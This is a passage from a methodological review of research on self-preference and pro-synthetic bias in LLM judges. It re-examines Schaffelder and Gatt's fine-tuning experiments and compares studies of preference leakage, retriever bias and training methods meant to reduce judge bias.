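After fine-tuning on human data, all five scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Schaffelder and Gatt take this to mean that the training removed every systematic preference, but a judge that ignores the texts would get the same scores.

Consider a judge that always answers "A". Llama's summary scores 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its average is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The other summary in the pair also averages 0.5, and so do both summaries in each of the other 999 pairs. Every writer's mean is then 0.5, which gives

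SPB score = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

Pro-synthetic bias = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

A judge that always gives the first text the same score s will give each summary an average of 0.5, whatever s is, because the summary scores s in one order and 1 − s in the other. The GPT-3.5 control that Panickssery and colleagues trained to always answer "1" scored exactly 0.5.

Llama-3.1-8B may already have chosen mostly by order before the training, at least when two texts were similar in quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, it picked the designated answer in both orders in only 8.0% of pairs of equally good answers by other models, so it made the same choice in both orders in only about 16% of those pairs. Fine-tuning may have extended this dependence on order to pairs that differ more in quality.

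Small judges also rarely favor human summaries as much as model-written ones. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges with an estimated 1 to 12 billion parameters, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum articles. All nine rarely chose the human summary. None had been fine-tuned on Databricks-Dolly-15K, so this does not rule out a real change in the human-tuned judge's preferences.

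The five writers' mean scores, which range from 0.49 to 0.51, are also closer together than we would expect if the judge had picked a clear winner in each pair regardless of order. Even if each writer won about half the time, a mean over 400 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.025, so the five means would probably spread more widely. The judge therefore seems to have had no clear preference in most pairs or to have chosen based on their order. The same training also lowered the model's rated answer quality from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5 in the paper's separate safety test.

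### Ratings of single summaries

The ratings from 1 to 5 are a useful check because the order of two texts cannot affect the rating of a single text. The table below shows the differences between average ratings.

| Judge | Fine-tuning data | Llama minus other models | Models minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (untuned) | 0.115 | 0.572 |
| | Single-source | 0.105 | 0.646 |
| | Multi-source | 0.104 | 0.526 |
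| | Human | 0.033 | 0.437 |
| 70B | None (untuned) | 0.020 | 1.061 |
| | Single-source (three sets) | 0.020 to 0.040 | 1.195 to 1.230 |
| | Multi-source (three sets) | 0.021 to 0.031 | 1.092 to 1.444 |
| | Human | −0.035 | 0.825 |

The human-tuned 8B judge gave human summaries an average score of 3.65 and the four models' summaries averages between 4.05 and 4.11, so it still distinguished the two kinds and rated the human ones 0.44 points lower. A judge that scores this way should choose the human summary in fewer than half of the pairs. This one chose the two kinds equally often, which suggests that it compared the summaries poorly, not that its preference had disappeared.

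The answer format may have contributed to this. Training on ordinary prose answers can make a model less likely to reply with just a letter. The preference score would not show this change, because it uses only the ratio between the two letters' probabilities.

The ratings give some support to the claim that human data reduces self-preference. After training on human data, Llama's advantage over the other models fell from 0.115 to 0.033 with the 8B judge and became a slight disadvantage with the 70B judge. Synthetic data barely changed the 8B judge's self-preference and left the 70B judge's the same or slightly higher. This is only weak evidence against an effect of synthetic data, because the ratings showed very little self-preference to reduce before the training.

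The ratings also qualify the finding that fine-tuning always reduced pro-synthetic bias. For all six 70B judges trained on synthetic data, the gap between their ratings of model and human summaries widened. The pairwise scores had little room to show an increase because the untuned judge's score was already near the maximum.

### The 70B judge still ranks the writers

The human-tuned 70B judge is better evidence that fine-tuning can reduce the bias, because it still clearly prefers some writers to others. The columns again show the fine-tuning data.

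| Summary writer | None (untuned) | Single-source, small | Multi-source, small | Single-source, medium | Multi-source, medium | Single-source, large | Multi-source, large | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
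| Command R+ | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Training on human answers moved Llama from first to third in the judge's ranking, behind Qwen and Mistral. A judge that ignored the texts could not have given Qwen 0.68, Command R+ 0.43 and the human writers 0.10. The judge's remaining SPB score of 0.060 comes entirely from the low scores it gave Command R+, since Llama's summaries score about 0.025 below the average for Qwen and Mistral.

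A judge can also weaken without ignoring the texts every time. Suppose it compares them as before in a share k of the pairs and ignores them in the rest. Every writer's score then moves towards 0.5:

new score = 0.5 + k · (old score − 0.5).

The SPB score and the pro-synthetic bias are both differences between such scores, so each shrinks to k times its old value. If weakening were the only change, we could calculate k from the fall in pro-synthetic bias and use it to predict the new SPB score. The table compares this prediction with the SPB score that Schaffelder and Gatt measured.

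| Judge and fine-tuning data | k | Predicted SPB score | Measured SPB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, single-source | 0.66 | 0.170 | 0.193 |
| 8B, multi-source | 0.55 | 0.143 | 0.159 |
| 70B, multi-source, small | 0.79 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| 70B, other synthetic sets | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.230 to 0.235 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| 70B, human | 0.80 | 0.191 | 0.060 |

For the 8B judge, weakening alone could explain the whole fall in the SPB score after training on synthetic data. The measured scores are slightly higher than weakening alone would predict. Weakening would also explain why training the judge on its own answers seemed to reduce both biases. Its preferences may have stayed the same but affected its judgments less often.

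For the 70B judge, weakening of this kind explains only about a quarter of the fall after training on human data (0.047 of 0.178), and very little of the fall after training on most of the synthetic sets. If the pro-synthetic bias fell partly for other reasons, weakening explains even less.

The judge might instead have failed only on close pairs. It could then still reject human summaries but no longer tell the three best models apart, which would make their scores nearly equal. Their scores of 0.64, 0.68 and 0.65 fit this quite well. However, the judge's single-text ratings put all five writers in the same order as its pairwise scores, with Qwen first and Llama third. Before the training, one method ranked Llama first and the other ranked Qwen first. The match after training suggests that the judge's rating of Llama really changed, although the differences between the top three are small.

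Even if fine-tuning really changed the judge's preferences, it may not have made the judge fairer. The untuned judge's preferences probably fit Llama's summaries especially well, since the same model wrote them. Changing these preferences in almost any direction is likely to lower the summaries' score. Without a gold judgement, we cannot tell whether third place is the right rank for them.

### Does the judge prefer its own new writing?

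Because the test uses only the original Llama models' summaries, a change in text quality can't explain a change in the scores. But the test doesn't show whether a fine-tuned judge now prefers its own new style instead.

Replacing the old summaries with new ones would create a different problem, because fine-tuning can damage a model's writing. Some of the models that Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned produced summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2". A judge could reject such text simply because it is bad, and so appear free of self-preference.

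A better test would have both the untuned and the fine-tuned judge compare old summaries with new ones. Suppose the untuned judge gives the old summaries a score of 0.80 and the fine-tuned judge gives the new ones 0.45. These scores would sum to 1 if the judges agreed, so a sum of 1.25 would show that at least one judge favours its own version. An outside judge could help show which one.

### One source or one model family?

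The single source was always a Llama model, so a lower SPB score after multi-source training may come from the variety of writers or from the smaller share of Llama text.

Three more data sets would help separate these causes: one with answers only by Qwen, one with answers by several models but none by Llama, and one with answers by several Llama models. If the number of models matters, answers by several models should reduce the score more than answers by one, even when all the models belong to the same family. If the family matters, the Qwen set should reduce the score about as much as the multi-source sets do.

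Length also complicates the comparison with human data. Human answers averaged 78.5 tokens, and model-written answers averaged 243.2. Human data had the largest effect, which is hard to explain by the smaller amount of training text, since less training would normally change a model less. But the judge may have learned to favor short texts, which would help any writer whose summaries are shorter.

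Researchers could check this by training a judge on model-written answers shortened to the length of the human ones. They could also match the lengths of the summaries being judged. Fang and colleagues did this by keeping only articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asking the models for 100 words. Their judges still rarely chose the human summaries, so length is unlikely to fully explain pro-synthetic bias.

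### How certain are the scores?

Schaffelder and Gatt used 100 articles and report one training run for each combination of judge and data. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), they answered "yes" when asked whether they reported descriptive statistics such as error bars. They give standard deviations and significance tests for the perplexities, but neither for the SPB scores.

Yang and colleagues' study of 20 judges gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. They calculated intervals by resampling their 100 prompts, keeping all the judgements on a prompt together. LongCat's excess self-choice of 0.307 had a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.350. Schaffelder and Gatt used a different measure and fewer pairs, but if their scores were about as uncertain, most of the differences between single-source and multi-source data would be too small to interpret from the separate scores.

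The difference between two judges' scores is probably more certain than either score alone, because both judges read the same summaries. Researchers could estimate the uncertainty in that difference by drawing many samples of the articles and recalculating it on each one. This would only capture uncertainty from the choice of articles. They would have to repeat the training to measure how much the result varies between runs.

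Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they fine-tuned only Llama-3.1 models of two sizes and that very large models might behave differently. They also say that quirks of the source models may have influenced the results, although they consider the variety of source models sufficient for the medium and large sets. All their data are in English. They do not discuss whether the results depend on low-rank adaptation, which they used in every run. Training all the weights might change the judges more, or damage them more. Repeating the experiment with Qwen or Gemma judges would show whether the effect is specific to Llama.

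### Tests of the judge's ability

The most useful figure to add would be how often each judge changes its choice when the texts swap places. Schaffelder and Gatt already ran every pair in both orders, so they could calculate this without a new experiment. A judge that always answers "A" changes its choice of text in every pair, and one that answers at random does so in half of them. Fang and colleagues also recorded whether a judge that changed its choice had picked whichever text came first or whichever came last, which distinguishes a consistent preference for one position from random answers.

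A second test would use pairs in which one text is clearly better, as in the discriminability test by Yang and colleagues. Researchers could make these pairs by changing names or numbers in good summaries written by other models. The judge would not see its own text, so reduced self-preference could not explain a fall in accuracy. Researchers would need more than 100 pairs to detect a moderate fall. They would also have to compare each judge with its untuned version, since Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.77 in the original test.

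Questions with checkable answers would allow a more direct test. The test would apply the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) to answers that Llama wrote before the fine-tuning, where the two explanations predict different results.

| Vote | If the bias fell | If the judge weakened |
|---|---|---|
| For its own correct answer | Stays high | Moves towards 50% |
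| For its own wrong answer | Falls | Moves towards 50% |
| For the correct one of two answers by other models | Stays the same | Moves towards 50% |

Mathematics would be an especially suitable test for the 8B judge. Before fine-tuning, the model voted for its own wrong answers in 29.5% of cases. Less bias should lower this figure, while random answering would raise it to about 50%.

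## What do other experiments show about training data and the bias?

Training data can affect a judge's verdicts by changing the judge, so that it rates the same texts differently, or by changing the writer, so that the same judge reads different texts. Schaffelder and Gatt changed only the judge, since every judge in their experiment read summaries by the original models. Other researchers changed the writer or both, so similar results can have different causes.

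### Judges that grade their own students

Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers and then use the large model to grade the small one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this gives the small model an unfair advantage. They use "preference leakage" to mean a judge's bias towards models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated.

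GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers separately, which produced three "students" from each model. They started from versions without instruction training, so that the students would not already have learned from another model's answers. The students answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the large models compared the answers in pairs. The judges were not fine-tuned, so this experiment tests how the text they judge affects the bias.

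These are the verdicts on AlpacaEval for two Mistral students.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers its own student. To express this as one number, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let AVG(i, j) be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score is

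PLS = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ].

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%, and GPT-4o's own figure of 55.1% is 19.9% higher. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is 16.9% higher. The mean of these two relative differences is 18.4%.

If there are no ties, the score equals d / (4m(1 − m)), where d is the difference between the win rates the two judges give the same student and m is that student's average win rate. For evenly matched students, the score is just d, which is 18.3 points here. The calculation is equivalent to adding up two judges' preference scores for their own texts, except that the texts come from the students. Like that sum, it cannot show which judge is biased. The same d also gives a higher score when the students are unequal, about 56% higher at an average win rate of 80%.

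Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average score over both benchmarks.

| Data generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
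| Llama-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect is large in some pairs and absent in others. The three highest scores all come from pairs that include Gemini, while Llama shows no leakage when paired with GPT-4o or Claude. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its students most relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, and Llama favoured its students least. Much of the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair may therefore come from Gemini.

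A third judge could help settle this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, checks whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude-written data. It flags a bias only if the judge differs from a control judge in the predicted direction and the 95% interval excludes zero. This comparison identifies the judge that deviates, provided the control has no similar preference.

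Differences of a few points between leakage scores mean little. Repeating the experiment hardly changed the scores, but rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from −1.5% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and Llama. The researchers also report that the smallest students cause the most leakage, but the average for Llama students fell only from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, and the peak for Qwen-2.5 was 35.4%, at 3 billion.

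### Relatives and second-generation students

The bias can appear even when the judge did not write the training answers. For the Mistral students, Li and colleagues compared several degrees of relation between the judge and the model that generated the data.

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
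| Generator is a student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a new Mistral model learned from answers written by a Mistral student. It was not trained on any answers by GPT-4o or Gemini. Those judges still favoured it almost as strongly as they favoured the first student, so whatever they prefer in the text persists through a second round of imitation.

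In the same-series comparison, GPT-4-Turbo judged a student of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged a student of Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series comparison, the judges were the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers attribute the low score of 2.8% to differences in architecture and training data. But the older judges may just be worse at comparing texts. Two judges that choose at random would agree on a win rate of 50%, which gives a score of zero.

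One precaution is to train with one judge and evaluate with another. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this for a ranking system, but notes that its models, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, probably share pre-training data and therefore some preferences. Choosing a judge from another developer thus makes the two judges less closely related, but not fully independent.

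### Mixing human and synthetic answers

Li and colleagues combined human-written and model-written answers in one data set, which Schaffelder and Gatt never did, but they used the data to train student models, not a judge. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers by GPT-4o or Gemini and replaced the rest, so that each Mistral student still learned from 30,000 examples. In one series, the replacements came from OASST, LIMA and MOSS, which the researchers describe as human-written. In the other, they came from other models, such as WizardLM and Falcon.

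The leakage score rose with the share of the original synthetic answers. The researchers found no threshold below which leakage disappeared and conclude that even a small share can cause it. They call the relation directly proportional. The full set gave scores of 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 18.4% on AlpacaEval, so if the relation were exactly proportional, a 10% share would give about 2.9% and 1.8%. Effects that small would be hard to distinguish from the changes that rewording a prompt can cause.

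The lower scores do not show that human text counteracts the preference. The replacements for both students came from the same pool, so at a share of 10% the students had learned from largely similar material and probably wrote alike. A judge then has little reason to favour either, whether the replacements are human or synthetic. Human authorship could be credited only if the human replacements lowered the score more than the synthetic ones at the same share, and the researchers do not conclude that they did.

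This experiment also doesn't show how training on a mixture of human and synthetic data affects a judge's preferences. GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges throughout, and only the student models' writing changed. An experiment equivalent to Schaffelder and Gatt's would train a judge on the mixtures and have it compare fixed summaries.

### Learning from answers, verdicts or examples

A model can also learn from another model's judgments without copying its answers. To test this, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on the human-written data. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose the better of two answers to every prompt, and the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the students on these choices. In a third condition, the researchers changed no weights and put four of the generator's answers into the prompt as examples.

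| What the student received | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| The generator's verdicts (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of its answers in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The researchers suggest that training on pairs of answers makes a model less likely to memorise its data. A simpler explanation is that a choice between two answers contains much less information about the generator's style than a full answer does. The training method also wasn't the only difference between the students, because the DPO students had already learned from human data how to answer.

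The 5.2% figure is the most direct evidence on whether models acquire a judge's preferences when trained on its verdicts, as they might when a developer trains a model on its own judgements. It suggests that they do, but only weakly after one round. Self-rewarding training uses several rounds, which this experiment did not test.

### What the students pass on

The judges could not identify their students. When each was shown two answers and asked which came from a model trained on its data, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. A small classifier trained on the students' answers told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% by chance. So the answers contain clear traces of their source, and the judges respond to something in them even though they can't name the source. Self-recognition alone therefore does not easily explain such preferences,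 at least if a model's stated answer is a fair test of recognition.

To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
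| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and format had the most effect. The researchers call the effect of wording minor, which fits the results for Llama and Gemini, but wording accounts for more than a third of the score for GPT and Gemini. Rewriting by Qwen also makes both answers sound somewhat like Qwen, so the rewriting itself may cause part of each reduction. For GPT and Llama, which had no leakage to remove, the scores stayed between 1.9% and 3.3%.

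Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing, where judging is more subjective. There is much less evidence from public rankings. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as a judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human votes on LMArena did. Li and colleagues count these models among GPT-4's students, but with only three models, the difference could have many other causes.

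### Two models trained on the same data

If a judge favours text that resembles its training data, two judges trained on the same data should disagree less. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which had been instruction-tuned, on UltraChat-200k, a large set of synthetic conversations. Each tuned model then judged its own answers against the other's. Their DBG scores, the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a gold panel gives them, were 2.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen.

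How far the scores fell is less clear. The paper gives the earlier scores as 10.5% and 2.1% in one sentence and as 6.1% and 7.6% in another, and assigns both pairs to the developers' instruction-trained versions. The first pair probably belongs to the models before instruction training, since the sentence that gives it describes a fall "after fine-tuning" and the fine-tuning started from those models. If so, Llama's score fell by 8.4 points and Qwen's by only 1.0. With 500 instructions, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

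The judges and their answers changed together, so the lower scores have at least three possible explanations:

- The judges' tastes may have moved closer to the panel's or to each other's.
- The two models may have begun to write so similarly that neither judge had much to favour.
- The answers may have become equally good, in which case even a judge that chose at random would have a DBG score of zero.

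As with Schaffelder and Gatt's judges, having the old and new judges each compare the old and new answers would help separate these explanations.

Changing the text alone can reverse a preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared passages by human writers with passages by models, first with examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on high-quality books. After the fine-tuning, expert readers' preference for the human passages on writing quality fell by 44.9 percentage points, and both experts and lay readers preferred the models' writing. The readers were people, so the result doesn't show how model judges would respond. But if a model judge similarly came to reject machine text less often, or to favour it more, better writing could account for the whole change.

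Instruction training raises the same difficulty. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6% without instruction training and 0.2% with it. The drop could reflect better judging rather than less bias, because the version without instruction training is a poor judge. A judge choosing at random would also score 25.6% if the panel preferred that version's answers in 24.4% of pairs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an effect in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-70B's predictions became more certain when it read text that it had written in the same persona, and matching the persona mattered only after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Greater certainty is not a preference, so instruction training could make a model react more distinctly to its own text and still judge it more fairly.

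### Search models with fixed texts

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) is a closer parallel to Schaffelder and Gatt's design. It studies dense retrievers, search models that turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and rank passages by how well they match the query. These models do not judge quality, but they can favour machine-written passages, and training can change that. Xion and Nejdl held the passages fixed and varied the training. They used two collections, scientific claims (SciFact) and everyday questions (NQ320K), in which each human passage came with a Llama 2 rewrite that kept its meaning.

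They scored how high the relevant human and machine passages ranked, and divided the difference by the average of the two scores. For the retriever Contriever on SciFact, the scores for first place were 27.7 for human and 22.7 for machine passages. The difference is 5.0 and the average 25.2, which gives a preference for human text of about 20%. (The formula in the paper divides by the sum, but the published values are twice as large.)

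| Retriever | Collection | Before supervised training | After training on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 |
| | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 |
| | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 |

Positive values mean a preference for human passages, and negative values a preference for machine passages. Before supervised training, the sign varied with the model and the collection. After training on MS MARCO, all four values were negative. The measure exaggerates differences when a retriever performs badly, as E5 did on SciFact before this training (5.3 against 20.3), so the signs of the values are more reliable than their sizes.

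Microsoft first released MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages, in 2016, long before chatbot text was common online. Training on human text can therefore produce a preference for machine text, the reverse of what happened to Schaffelder and Gatt's judges. The training task may explain the difference. Their judges learned to write humanlike answers, while a retriever learns to match queries with relevant passages. A Llama 2 rewrite may state the relevant point more plainly, which would make it easier to match.

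Who wrote the training text still mattered. When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on the human passages from either collection, the preferences shifted inconsistently, but retrievers trained on Llama 2's versions of the same passages came to strongly prefer machine text. The two versions had the same meaning and similar lengths, averaging 202 and 193 for SciFact, so this comparison isolates authorship better than one between short human answers and model answers three times as long.

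They also tested familiarity by adding a word-prediction layer to the trained retrievers and using it to calculate perplexity. Perplexity agreed with relevance at a rate near chance, which the researchers take as evidence against the perplexity explanation. Similarly, the perplexity of Schaffelder and Gatt's judges on human text did not reliably track the judges' bias. But a retriever does not learn to predict text, so a layer added afterwards is a rather indirect measure of how familiar a text is to the retriever.

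### Training a judge against the bias

Panickssery and colleagues had increased self-preference by training models to recognise their own summaries. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce it by training a judge on better verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided the reference judgement. The researchers discarded pairs in which a verdict changed with the order of the summaries. They sorted the rest into three groups: pairs where Llama chose its own summary and the panel disagreed (illegitimate self-preference), pairs where it chose its own and the panel agreed, and pairs where it chose GPT-3.5's and the panel agreed.

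The researchers then trained Llama with DPO, using the panel's choices as the preferred answers. The summaries stayed the same, so any change in the votes came from the judge.

The main alternative was steering, which leaves the weights alone. While the model reads a pair, the researchers add a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to its internal activations at one layer. In contrastive activation addition, the vector is

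v = average activation when the vote was unbiased − average activation when it was biased.

A second method optimises the vector until the desired vote becomes likely. The researchers built vectors both for prompts that hid who wrote the summaries and for prompts that revealed it. They also tried a plain warning about self-preference. The table shows how often each method changed Llama's vote. An ideal method would change every vote in the first column and none in the other two.

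| Method | Own summary, against the panel | Own summary, with the panel | GPT-3.5's summary, with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Contrastive steering, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Contrastive steering, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised steering, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised steering, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

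Contrastive steering achieved the paper's headline figure of 97% by making Llama vote against its own summaries almost regardless of merit. The steering reversed 87% to 93% of Llama's votes for its own summaries that the panel considered right. The best optimised vector changed about half of the valid votes in both groups, as a coin toss would. When authorship was shown, it changed more valid votes than invalid ones.

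The row for the warning makes little sense as printed, because it would mean the judge kept every bad vote for itself and reversed every good one. It would make sense if the last two figures were the shares of votes that stayed the same, in which case the warning changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues also found that warnings didn't help. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones in pairs that involved its students, and measured how often it wrongly favoured one side over the other. The imbalance was 17.8 points without a warning and 18.3 with one. Estimating the bias on similar held-out cases and correcting for it reduced the imbalance to 7.3 points.

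DPO was the only method that changed far more invalid votes than valid ones. Whether it made the judge more accurate depends on how many votes fell into each group, which can be estimated from the human check of 283 panel verdicts. People agreed with the panel in 84.7% of the cases where Llama had rightly chosen itself, 90.5% where it had rightly chosen GPT-3.5, and 43.8% where it had supposedly been biased. The overall agreement of 80.2% means that the supposedly biased votes made up between 11% and 22% of the total. In every 100 votes, DPO would then have corrected 5 to 11 and made 6 to 10 wrong, so the judge's accuracy may hardly have changed by the panel's own standard.

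The 43.8% is an even greater problem because it means that people agreed with the panel less than half the time in the cases the methods were supposed to correct, so many of Llama's "biased" votes may have been reasonable. A method that matched human opinion would have changed fewer than half of those votes, and a rate of 97% would be far too high. Two of the researchers also worked on the later study by Roytburg and colleagues, in which only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained after a control that replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's. *Breaking the Mirror* did not use this control. Its description of the DPO training also includes no held-out summaries, so the 49% may overstate how well the correction works on new ones.

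### Preference labels and counterfactual pairs

Other researchers train judges to ignore particular features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) takes answers that people have compared and alters features such as length, concrete detail or signs of gender and race, while trying to keep the quality the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses similar counterfactual pairs to counter a preference for lists, jargon and vagueness. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains small judges on both answers from pairs in which one meets a criterion and the other fails it.

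Success with features such as length and lists would not establish that self-preference falls too. A researcher can lengthen an answer or remove a list, but can't change an answer's author while keeping everything else the same. The closest equivalent would be to train the judge on pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, that express the same content equally well, and to reward it for giving both the same score.

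Training a judge on verdicts also risks turning it into a classifier for one task instead of a general evaluator, as happened to fine-tuned judges in work cited by *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. The same paper describes reinforcement learning for judges, as in J1, which rewards correct and consistent verdicts, and repeated training on a judge's own verdicts, as in Self-Taught Evaluator. Self-Taught Evaluator keeps only the verdicts that match a label fixed in advance, which should keep the judge from learning some of its own errors. The paper's own pairs would suit reinforcement learning or DPO, but it tests only supervised fine-tuning.

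### The experiments side by side

The table groups the experiments by what the training changed. Only experiments that kept the texts fixed can show a change in a judge's or retriever's preferences.

| Study | What the training changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffelder and Gatt | The judge, with human, single-source or multi-source answers | The summaries | SPB score fell with all data, most with human data |
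| Barzdukas and colleagues | The judge, with a panel's verdicts (DPO) | The summaries | 49% of votes against the panel changed, and 8% to 11% of valid votes |
| Xion and Nejdl | A retriever, with MS MARCO or Llama 2's rewrites | The passages | Preference moved towards machine text in most cases |
| Li and colleagues | The writer, with a judge's answers | The judges | Average leakage of up to 35.4%, but none in some pairs |
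| Li and colleagues | The writer, with mixtures | The judges | Leakage rose with the share of the judge's answers |
| Li and colleagues | The writer, with a judge's verdicts (DPO) | The judges | Leakage of 5.2% |
| *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* | The writer, with high-quality books | The human readers | Readers came to prefer the models' text |
| Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues | Judge and writer, with the same synthetic conversations | Neither | DBG scores fell to 2.1% and 1.1% |
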